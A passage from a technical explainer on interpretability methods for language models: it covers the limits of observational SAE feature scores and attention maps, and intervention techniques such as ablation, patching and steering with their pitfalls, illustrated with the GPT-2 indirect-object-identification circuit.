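Features of the layer's input, such as the "correct answer" features on option B, describe the same residual vectors from which the head computes its keys, so a token that stands out in one display is likely to stand out in the other. This agreement isn't mathematically guaranteed, because a feature at a key position may add nothing to the attention score. Even close agreement doesn't show whether later layers used the information.

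More sophisticated scores can also agree with one another without being right. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. SHAP divides a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds when combined with different sets of the others. They trained a small neural network to classify film reviews as positive or negative from 116 SAE features of GPT-2 small, then used SHAP and two gradient-based methods to score each feature's importance to this classifier. Correlations between the three sets of scores ranged from 0.42 to 0.80.

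Next, the researchers steered each feature in GPT-2 itself and measured the change in the logit difference between "wonderful" and "awful". The scores correlated with the size of these changes at only 0.20 to 0.28, and were not reliably related to their direction. One likely reason is that all three methods explained the classifier, which may depend on features that GPT-2 hardly uses. The methods could therefore agree with each other because they explain the classifier accurately, and still be wrong about GPT-2.

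Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a sentiment clause to a neutral sentence, the methods could often identify the features whose activations had changed (an AUROC of 0.792, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the methods did little better than chance (0.520), so the methods were much better at detecting a feature's presence than its absence.

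### What activations and outputs leave open

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of the two-feature problem. Let $H$ be the activations on a prompt and $F(H)$ the output that the rest of the model computes from them. An intervention adds an edit $\Delta(H)$ to the activations. Its first-order effect, averaged over prompts, is

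$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(H)^\top \nabla F(H)\right]$$

This is the attribution-patching estimate. Guo and colleagues ask whether anyone could work out $\alpha$ from recorded activations and outputs alone. Correlations, comparisons between groups of prompts and linear probes use only this data.

In general, the answer is no. Let $V$ contain every direction along which the activations differ between prompts, let $\zeta$ be a vector at right angles to all of $V$, and let $x_1$ be the activation on one of the prompts. Now define a second function:

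$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta^\top (x - x_1)$$

On every prompt in the data, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero. The two functions give the same outputs on these prompts, so any score based on the data is the same for both. But under the second function, the average edit $\bar{u}$ has effect $\alpha + \bar{u}^\top \zeta$. If $\bar{u}$ has a component outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to make this effect any real number.

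In the opening example, the two activations are always equal, so the data don't show what happens when they differ. The function $m = 2f_2 + t(f_1 - f_2)$ fits all three prompts for every value of $t$. Removing the first feature changes the output by $-t f_1$, but the prompts don't determine $t$, so the effect is unknown and could be zero.

The proof assumes that we know nothing else about $F$. If the model's weights are available, one backward pass per prompt gives the gradient, which determines the effect of small edits. The result therefore limits only what we can learn from records of activations and outputs.

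Guo and colleagues also measured how much of a typical steering edit lay outside $V$ in their own data. Within groups of prompts with the same task, answer and length, the median share was over 99.9% of the edit's length. This figure mostly reflects the size of the groups. None had more than eleven prompts, which span at most ten directions in a space of thousands, so almost any edit would lie almost entirely outside $V$. Still, researchers who explain one response often compare it with only a handful of similar prompts, so almost any edit they make would also lie mostly outside the directions those prompts span.

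### The gap between a probe and an intervention

To turn a correlation into a predicted effect, one can fit a straight line to the output as a function of a feature's activation and use its slope. Guo and colleagues call the change this probe predicts $\rho$ and show that its difference from $\alpha$ is exactly

$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

Three small examples from their appendix each isolate one of these terms:

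| Activation $x$ on the prompts | Output | Edit | $\rho$ | $\alpha$ | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | $s = -2$ |
| Two features, always equal | $x_2$ | add 1 to $x_1$ | 1 | 0 | $c = 1$ |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | $e = -0.5$ |

The term $s$, called the Stein residual, is due to curvature. In the first row, the line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the gradient of $x^3$ at both points is 3.

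The term $c$ is the omitted-variable term. Other activations vary along with the feature, so the probe's estimate for the feature includes their effects, as in the two-feature example. The omitted activations can also be at other tokens. A probe that uses only the last position can't predict the effect of removing a feature from earlier positions.

The term $e$ is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. Removing a feature makes a large edit where the feature is strong and none where it is inactive. If the model is also more sensitive where the feature is strong, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives the wrong result. Steering adds the same amount on every prompt, so $e$ is zero for steering.

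The last row of the table also shows a weakness of $\alpha$. Setting the activation to 0 lowers the output by 1 on half of the prompts and doesn't change it on the other half, so the actual average change is −0.5. The probe's prediction was correct, while $\alpha$ overstated the change by a factor of two. Curvature can make either prediction wrong, and experiments are needed to determine which is closer in real models.

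### "In Turkey, people commonly speak"

Guo and colleagues compared the predictions with real interventions in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on eleven tasks ranging from naming capitals to arithmetic. They chose most of the features with FDFI, a method that estimates a feature's importance from activations and outputs while accounting for correlations between features. For the features FDFI selected, $\alpha$ under steering was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's slope.

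In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Removing the top-ranked of the 39 features FDFI had selected for this task raised the probability only to 0.353. Removing the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although this edit was only a quarter as large, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The gradient predicted both changes closely.

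The example illustrates the point well, but it is weak evidence of how large such effects usually are. On two similar prompts, removing the 23rd feature raised the probability of "Arabic" only from 0.448 to 0.462 and of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629. Guo and colleagues selected the example after seeing their main results, using a rule that required features chosen by gradient to have a larger effect than those chosen by FDFI.

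The broader test covered thousands of single-feature ablations. Among those that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, depending on the model. The probe did so in only 17% to 35%.

The figures of 17% to 35% look worse than guessing, but they exaggerate how bad probes are. The researchers counted a prediction of no change as wrong, and the probe predicts no change for every feature that is inactive at the last position. This problem nearly disappeared when they used probes that averaged over positions. Those probes were still unreliable, and the signs of their predictions disagreed with $\alpha$ in 16% to 54% of cases.

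Gradients also have limits. When the researchers steered a feature by up to its highest observed activation, $\alpha$ nearly always had the right sign. At five times that maximum, $\alpha$ was usually far from the actual response per unit of steering.

### Does this apply to attention features?

All four SAEs in these experiments decomposed the residual stream. Guo and colleagues say that their formula for the gap holds for any layer and any set of features, but their proof assumes that the output depends on the prompt only through the decomposed activations. This assumption is true of the residual stream at all positions, because later layers have no other input. It isn't true of an attention layer's output, because later layers also receive the residual stream that bypasses the attention layer, so two prompts could produce the same attention output and different answers.

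One can repair the argument by letting $H$ include both the attention output and the residual stream that bypasses the heads, and allowing the edit to change only the attention output. The non-identification result then applies to attention features too. If anything, a probe on these features is at greater risk from omitted variables, because the heads compute their output from the same stream that bypasses them. The percentages may not carry over, because they come from residual-stream features at one layer per model, and features of the attention output could give better or worse results.

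### Labels that don't predict effects

A label based on the texts that activate a feature most can give the wrong idea of what the feature does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that was most active in disclaimers about being an AI. The unmodified model included such a disclaimer in 87.5% of its answers about its identity. When they added more of the feature at a moderate strength, the model often began to write like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers were gone.

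Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent. The result was cleaner in Gemma-2-2B, where subtracting a similar feature replaced the disclaimers with a collective "we". A search through the 50 top-ranked features in Qwen found no other such coherent switch, partly because the text had usually broken down by the time the voice changed. It is unclear how common these switches are.

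Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen recommend testing a label by intervening on single features, groups of features and random directions, each at several strengths. In Qwen, they suppressed three features they had labelled as philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe and tyre-changing instructions intact. When they suppressed all three, the sentences stayed grammatical but filled up with placeholder words. Random directions that distorted the residual stream by the same amount rarely had this effect. A detector for placeholder text flagged 7 of 72 completions with the three features suppressed and 6 of 2,400 with random directions.

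Neither the labels nor the single-feature tests suggested that these features could matter for recipes. But the interventions made the residual vectors about one and a half times as long and acted on every token, including tokens where the features were inactive. They show what the directions do under strong steering, which may differ from what the features contribute when the model writes a recipe normally.

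An SAE feature may fail to activate even when the SAE has learned the right direction. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained SAEs on a toy model with known true features. A true feature counted as found if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. In a poor SAE, 17 of the 22 matching features never fired when the true feature was present, so removing them did nothing. In a good SAE, 2 of the 22 matching features never fired when the true feature was present.

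Some of these failures arise because the toy model stores two true features in opposite directions. A single SAE direction then matches both features, but it fires for only one because SAE activations can't be negative. Steering along this direction still affects the other feature. In a public SAE for GPT-2 small, Bal matched only seven concepts, and one of the matching features was similarly inactive for its concept.

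An interpretable feature may not be evidence that the model learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature, then used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. In many settings, the descriptions worked about as well for the random models as for the trained ones, especially in the larger models.

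A feature can have a good description even in a model with random weights, which hasn't learned to answer questions, so a good description alone can't show that a feature helps produce an answer. Heap and colleagues suggest that the structure may come from the text. Most words and topics are rare, and a random network may preserve enough of this sparsity for an SAE to find it. When they destroyed this structure by giving every occurrence of a token a new random embedding, the description scores fell to near chance.

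The one clear difference was that features in the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those in the random models mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth. A feature that tracks something abstract is therefore better evidence of learned computation than one that responds to a single word, but its presence doesn't show that the model uses it to produce a given answer.

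### Using scores to find candidates

Observational scores are still useful, because an SAE can have more than 100,000 features and testing them all thoroughly is impractical. Guo and colleagues regard such scores as a good way to find candidates. Kadem and Zheng similarly consider attention heat maps useful for forming hypotheses about heads, which researchers then have to test. Those tests need care too, since a head ablation is "not self-certifying evidence of a specific causal role" (*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, 2026).

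*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) demonstrates this approach by first linking sets of features to tasks by association and then removing them. Accuracy fell in all 12 combinations of task and SAE type, by 4 to 82 percentage points. The association alone would not have shown which sets had such large effects. In one case, removing nine features lowered accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine others with similar activation frequency and strength left it at 93.6% on average.

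Some observational scores are better than others at predicting which features affect a response. Tiwari and colleagues flipped 6.1% of the answers when they chose features only by how closely the features' directions matched the probe's, and 17.6% when they also took the features' activations into account. Guo and colleagues removed sets of up to ten features on new prompts. The sets chosen by gradient had larger effects than those chosen by simple correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. They had larger effects than the sets chosen by FDFI in 23 of the 28, but their average advantage over FDFI could have been due to the particular tasks.

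The greater danger may be that a shortlist leaves out a causal feature. A researcher who ranks features by correlation and tests only the top ten will never test a feature that is equally active on every prompt, however much the answer depends on it. Ranking by gradient can find such a feature because the method doesn't rely on variation between prompts. But it can miss components whose effect passes through a saturated softmax, so it makes sense to take candidates from both lists.

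## Testing heads and features by intervention

Researchers test a candidate head or feature by running the model again with that head or feature's activation replaced and comparing the outputs. The result depends on the replacement they choose.

### Ablation and patching

Zero ablation sets a head's output or a feature's activation to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output or activation with its average over a set of prompts, and resampled ablation replaces it with its value on another random prompt.

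Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results for the same feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 2 on every prompt in a task, and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit difference. Zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 1.0. Mean ablation over the same prompts changes nothing, because the average is also 2. Zero ablation tests whether the feature matters at all, while mean ablation tests only whether its variation between prompts matters.

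Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used mean ablation in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* to study how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over many prompts. The average keeps what the prompts have in common, such as their grammar, and removes information about particular names, so later layers still receive fairly normal activations. But an average can be unlike any real activation. If a head writes in one direction on half the prompts and in the opposite direction on the other half, its average output is close to zero. Resampled ablation always inserts a real activation from another prompt, but this can push the model towards that prompt's answer, so it is best to average the results over many resampled prompts.

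In patching, the experimenter picks a second prompt that differs from the original in a chosen respect. Noising runs the model on the original prompt but replaces one activation with its counterpart from the altered prompt. If the answer changes, it depended on what the replaced activation carried. Denoising runs the model on the altered prompt with one activation from the original. If the original answer returns, that activation was enough to restore it.

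Noising and denoising can give opposite results, so it is worth doing both. If two heads carry the same fact and either is enough, noising one changes nothing, but denoising either one restores the answer. If the answer needs both heads, noising either one destroys it, but denoising only one doesn't restore it.

### Steering

Ablation tests what a feature contributed at its actual strength, and steering tests what its direction can do. Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, steered features of Gemma-3-4B-IT by adding a multiple of the feature's direction at every token:

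$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha\, f_m^{\max}\, d_m$$

Here $f_m^{\max}$ is the feature's highest activation in the researchers' data, and they set $\alpha$ to 2 and −2. For each feature, they generated 72 steered answers to 12 prompts and compared them with 36 unsteered answers, because the model's answers vary between samples even without steering. A language model judged the differences, and the researchers kept a feature only if its effect was visible in at least 10 of 12 answers for at least two combinations of prompt type and steering direction.

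With $\alpha = -2$, this formula subtracts twice the feature's highest activation at every token, so the effect can differ from that of removing the feature, as in Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's steering grids. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats steering as a separate stage from locating the components responsible for a behaviour. This division is sensible because a direction can help control a model even if it didn't contribute to the model's original answer.

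### Editing a feature where one head reads it

Removing a feature from the residual stream affects every later component that reads it, so to test whether the feature influences where one head attends, an experimenter can edit only that head's queries or keys. Kamath and colleagues made this kind of edit to small groups of heads, which stopped Haiku from repeating "Sally" and changed its answer about the banana.

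*Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*, a post about a two-week project, describes SAEs trained on the query and key vectors of an induction head in a two-layer model without MLPs. After "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D", the model predicts "urs", the next piece of "Dursley", with a probability of 0.89. Replacing the real queries and keys with SAE reconstructions lowered this to 0.88. Removing one key feature, which marks tokens that follow "D", lowered it to 0.008. Keeping this feature and removing all other key features gave 0.78, even though about a hundred key features are typically active on a token.

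A second test used sequences of random tokens, each repeated once, with "D" at the same place in both copies. Removing the feature from the keys in the first copy harmed the prediction after "D" much more than the predictions after other tokens, so the edit was specific. But when the experimenter removed all the other features at the token after "D", they had to increase the remaining feature's strength fivefold to restore a high probability. The feature was therefore necessary in both texts but close to sufficient only in the first text.

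### Keeping the reconstruction error

To remove a feature and nothing else, one subtracts its contribution from the original activation:

$$\tilde{a} = a - f_m(a)\, d_m = \sum_{n \neq m} f_n(a)\, d_n + b_{\text{dec}} + \varepsilon(a)$$

If the experimenter instead builds the new activation from the remaining features and leaves out $\varepsilon$, the edit removes both the feature and the reconstruction error, and removing the error can have the larger effect. The same post reports that in head 5.1 of GPT-2 small, SAE reconstruction alone lowered the attention to "urs" from 0.63 to 0.13. A researcher who removed a feature from this reconstruction and compared the result with the original model would blame the feature for a drop that the SAE had caused.

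Another option is to leave the error out of both runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* does this when it measures how a feature changes the logits, so the two runs differ only in the feature. Both runs then use a slightly altered model, which is a drawback. The paper adds the error back in its accuracy tests.

The error term also deserves a test of its own. Makelov and colleagues keep it and replace everything else with the average activation:

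$$a \leftarrow \mathbb{E}[a] + \varepsilon(a)$$

If the model still does the task, the error contains enough information for it, and the features weren't necessary.

### Random controls

A large enough change in almost any direction will affect a model's answer, if only by disrupting later computations. Researchers therefore repeat the edit at the same tokens with random vectors of the same length, to find out how much of the effect is due to the edit's size. Suppose removing a feature lowers the logit difference by 0.8. If a hundred random edits lower it by 0.1 on average and never by more than 0.3, the feature's direction matters. If they typically lower it by 0.7, the experiment provides little evidence that it does.

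Random directions are a fairly weak control, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most of them overlap very little with any direction the model uses. Removing other real features is a stricter control. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* compares each targeted set with 20 same-sized sets of other features that are active about as often and as strongly. With one type of SAE, removing five targeted features lowered accuracy on a copying task from 100% to 95.7%. Removing five similar features lowered it to 98.3% on average, so 1.7 points of the 4.3-point drop would be expected even if the features had not been chosen for the task.

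### Removing a head and a feature together

Suppose the logit difference on some prompt is 3.0. Removing a head lowers it to 1.0, removing a feature of the same layer's output lowers it to 1.5, and removing both lowers it to 1.0.

Removing the head alone lowers the logit difference by 2.0, and removing the feature alone lowers it by 1.5. Removing both lowers it by only 2.0, because removing the feature makes no difference once the head is gone. If the two contributed independently, removing both would lower it by 3.5, to −0.5. This suggests that the head writes the feature and later layers use it to favour the answer. If so, the feature carries 1.5 of the head's effect, and the remaining 0.5 comes from something else the head writes.

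Compensation could produce the same figures. Perhaps a different head writes the feature, so that the two routes are separate, and a backup head in a later layer adds 1.5 only when both are missing. Two further tests can distinguish these accounts:

| Intervention | Shared route | Separate routes with a backup head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Remove the head | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove the feature | 1.5 | 1.5 |
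| Remove both | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Remove both, with the backup head frozen | 1.0 | −0.5 |
| Remove only what the head writes along the feature | 1.5 | 3.0 |

Freezing the backup head means giving it the output it had in the original run, so it can't react to the removals. A simpler check is to see whether the feature is just as active in the run without the head. If it is, the head wasn't writing it.

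A neuron in a later layer could also produce these figures if it adds 2.0 when it receives both the head's output and the feature. Without the head, the neuron may already be at zero, so removing the feature can't lower it further. In that case the head and the feature work together, but the head doesn't write the feature, and there is no backup head to freeze.

### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

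Indirect object identification gave researchers an early opportunity to test heads and features together. In this task, a model must complete a sentence with the name that has occurred only once. For example, the correct completion of "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to" is "Mary". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with 26 attention heads.

In Wang and colleagues' account, duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Four heads in layers 7 and 8, called S-inhibition heads (S is the repeated name, the subject), carry this information to the end of the prompt. There it enters the queries of the name mover heads, which then attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and copy "Mary" to the output. Part of the information concerns the position of the first "John", but Wang and colleagues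 couldn't say how the model represents that position.

Kissane and colleagues returned to this question in 2024 with their SAE for layer 5, which contains induction heads. They wrote the layer's output at the second occurrence of the repeated name as a sum of features plus the reconstruction error, then set one feature at a time to zero. Hundreds of features were active at that position on at least one prompt, but only three lowered the average logit difference between the two names by more than 0.2 when zeroed. Removing the error had little effect compared with removing these features.

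All three features were active on repeated tokens, and all depended on the word "and". Two seemed to indicate that the token had appeared earlier just before "and", and these mattered most in prompts that begin like "When John and Mary". The third seemed to indicate that the token had appeared just after "and", and it mattered most in prompts like "When Mary and John". The team attributed all three mainly to induction head 5.5. The head's attention pattern would have shown ordinary induction in both kinds of prompt, so the pattern alone would not have revealed the difference.

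To check whether the S-inhibition heads used these features, the researchers removed each feature only from the values that those heads read. This method, called path patching, changes the activation that one later component receives without changing it for the others. The same three features stood out, as expected if the S-inhibition heads carry them to the end of the prompt.

The features suggested that the model tracks whether the repeated name first came before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues tested this hypothesis without SAEs, by patching the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second occurrence of the repeated name. The new outputs came from prompts with different names, extra text at the start, and extra text between the name's two occurrences. Only the name's position relative to "and" stayed the same. The model kept 93% of the logit difference, where 0% is the result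 of zeroing these outputs and 100% is the result of leaving them unchanged.

In the second experiment, the other prompt differed from the original only in having "alongside" instead of "and", and the model kept just 43%. This counts against the alternative that the features only mark the first or second name in the sentence, because the names are in the same order in both prompts. Five other replacements for "and" gave similar results, from 29% for "including" to 68% for "plus".

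Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that "and" matters, but it doesn't seem to determine the signal alone, since 43% of the effect survived without it. The model may treat similar words partly like "and". A related feature in layer 3 also responds to "or". Alternatively, the model may have used the identity of the repeated name, which the second experiment left intact. Removing that information in the first experiment had little effect, but it may matter more when position information is missing.

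Kissane and colleagues also examined how these features affect the queries of name mover head 9.9 along one path, through S-inhibition head 8.6. They measured the attention score for the second name in the prompt. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in this score over 100 prompts, and terms with reconstruction errors explained about 15%. The pairs lowered the score when the second name was the repeated one and raised it when that name was the right answer. The S-inhibition head therefore seems to promote the right name as well as suppress the wrong one. The evidence for this is a decomposition of the score, not an intervention on the eight pairs.

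### Comparing SAEs with supervised features

Because researchers know which properties of these prompts matter, they can compute a feature for each property directly. The resulting set, a supervised feature dictionary, gives SAEs something to be compared with. The first version of the work by Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) used three properties: the right name, the repeated name, and which of them comes first. The feature for a value is the average activation on prompts with that value, minus the overall average:

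$$u_{\text{right name = Mary}} = \mathbb{E}\left[a \mid \text{right name = Mary}\right] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

One method approximates an activation as the overall average plus one vector for each property. To change the correct name from Mary to Anna, it subtracts Mary's vector and adds Anna's. The edit counts as accurate if it leads to the same next token as patching in the activation from a prompt that has Anna in Mary's place.

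An SAE might represent the same information with different features, so a search chose which ones to remove or add, changing at most two in the main comparison. The evaluation also measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Otherwise, an SAE with one feature for every combination of names and order could do well by exchanging the whole activation, even though it hadn't separated the three properties.

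In the 2024 version, the SAE features were interpretable but controlled the model less well than the supervised features did. In the final 2025 version, Makelov and colleagues found that the original SAE design still did markedly worse than supervised features, but that two newer designs, gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs, were competitive with them. SAEs with fixed random directions did significantly worse than trained ones, so the training had helped.

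The newer SAEs had unusually good conditions. They were trained on prompts from the task, and the TopK SAEs used three active features per activation, matching the number of properties. SAEs of the original design did even worse when trained on general web text than when trained on the task. The comparison shows that SAEs can separate known properties well enough to edit them, but a typical public SAE might not do so for an unfamiliar task.

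Makelov and colleagues also described two problems that can make ablation effects look too small. In feature occlusion, an SAE learns only the stronger of two properties in an activation, even when it is only slightly stronger. The weaker property then has no feature of its own for a researcher to remove. In over-splitting, an SAE divides a property with two values, such as the order of the names, among many features. Removing one of them may do little even if the property is essential. Testing groups of features helps with over-splitting, and testing the reconstruction error can reveal some cases of occlusion.

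### When other heads compensate

When researchers remove a head, later heads may take over part of its work, which is called the hydra effect. For example, the account of indirect object identification in GPT-2 small includes three name mover heads and eight backup name mover heads, which do much more of the copying when the name movers are removed.

Removing a head can lower the logit difference by much less than the head contributed to it in the original run. The drop measures only how much the model depends on having that head.

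To keep backup heads from hiding a head's effect, researchers can repeat the removal with the suspected backups frozen at their original outputs, or remove the head and its backups together. Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the other heads in the "Sally" experiment for this reason. Freezing every later head, however, would also block the normal routes by which a head affects the answer. An S-inhibition head, for example, would seem to have almost no effect, since it works through the name movers.

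### Copies at other tokens

A model often stores the same information at several tokens. If both "1945" and the line break after it carry a "correct answer" feature, removing the feature from "1945" may not change the answer, because later heads can still read the feature from the line break. A researcher who edited only "1945" would wrongly conclude that the feature doesn't matter.

One way to avoid this is to edit every token that might carry the information, as Kamath and colleagues did when they weakened the features across a whole answer option. Denoising can then show which tokens are enough by themselves. The random control should cover the same tokens, because editing ten tokens usually disrupts a model more than editing one.

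The accuracy tests in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* removed features only at the last token of the prompt. Later heads could still retrieve information from earlier tokens, so small effects in these tests may understate how much the model relies on some of these features at earlier tokens.

### Unnatural activations

An edited activation may be unlike any the model encountered in training, and the model's response may then reveal little about its normal behaviour. Zeroing a head or steering strongly can produce such activations, and so can combining two features that are each ordinary but never occur together in real text.

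The logit difference may not show how much an SAE reconstruction changes the model's predictions. When Kissane and colleagues replaced attention outputs with SAE reconstructions on the name task, the average logit difference stayed roughly the same for layers 1 to 6 and rose for the last few layers. That rise could pass for an improvement, but the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary had changed considerably, as measured by the KL divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities. The researchers suspect that the SAEs for the last few layers missed the heads that normally lower the right name's logit.

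It is safer to take replacement values from real prompts, use the weakest edit that changes the answer, and check the probabilities of all next tokens. If a moderate edit and a resampled activation have similar effects, the result is less likely to depend on an unnatural activation.

### Patching a direction that the model doesn't use

Replacing an activation's component along a single direction, such as a feature's, can change the model's answer through a path that is normally inactive. Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and −1 when it is "John", but it has no effect on later layers. Each unit of the second would add 4 to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", but its value is always 0 on real prompts. Neither coordinate therefore affects the logit difference on those prompts.

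Now take the activation $(1, 0)$ from a "Mary" prompt and patch it along the diagonal $d = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$, using the activation $(-1, 0)$ from a "John" prompt:

$$(1, 0) + \left[\left((-1, 0) - (1, 0)\right) \cdot d\right] d = (1, 0) + (-1, -1) = (0, -1)$$

Patching along the diagonal lowers the logit difference by 4 because the patch turns a difference in the ignored coordinate into a change in the dormant one. The diagonal can therefore seem to carry the name to the output when it does not. This is called a subspace patching illusion, and it can also affect SAE features, because a feature's direction may mix ignored and dormant directions.

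A good check is to patch the whole activation. Here that gives $(-1, 0)$ and leaves the output unchanged, which makes the large effect of patching only part of the activation suspicious. This check isn't conclusive, because a whole activation can also contain two real effects that cancel. Another check is to repeat the patch using only the part of the direction that later layers read. In the example, this is the second coordinate, which is 0 on both prompts, so the effect disappears. Comparing the edited activation with real ones also helps, because its second coordinate is −1, which never occurs on real prompts.

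### Effects that depend on the context

Even a carefully measured effect may not apply to other prompts. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, from July 2026, examines this in Gemma-2-2B. Its experiments removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and recorded the change in every logit each time. With each change scaled to a vector $v_i$ of length 1, the average similarity between contexts is

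$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq k} v_i^\top v_k$$

A value near 1 means that removing the feature changes the logits in nearly the same direction every time. Removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same vector from the residual stream, so any difference in direction comes from how later layers respond.

The researchers selected 239 features from three types of SAE for tasks such as copying a token, applying a rule from the prompt or translating a word. Only three features had effects with a single stable direction, and another three had effects within a small number of directions. Another 74 had diffuse effects, and the remaining 159 showed no pattern that the researchers could classify with their method.

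Features for facts about cities and their countries had more regular effects. Among those with enough data, between 14% and 36% had effects confined to a few directions, depending on the type of SAE. But effects along a single stable direction were still very rare, occurring for 25 of 10,632 features. The counts depend on the thresholds for each category, and all the features came from one layer of one model.

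Some of this variation is expected for copying features. A feature that helps the model copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise a different logit in each. Because the method compares effects on fixed tokens, such a feature could count as diffuse even if its role is consistent. A fairer test of that role would measure the logit difference between the token to be copied and an alternative.

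Steering effects can vary in a similar way. Danilov and colleagues could not classify some features because steering them had different effects in ordinary answers, role play and stories. A researcher making a general claim about a feature should therefore repeat the intervention on varied prompts and report the spread of effects as well as the average. A claim about one response requires the effect measured on that prompt rather than an average over others.
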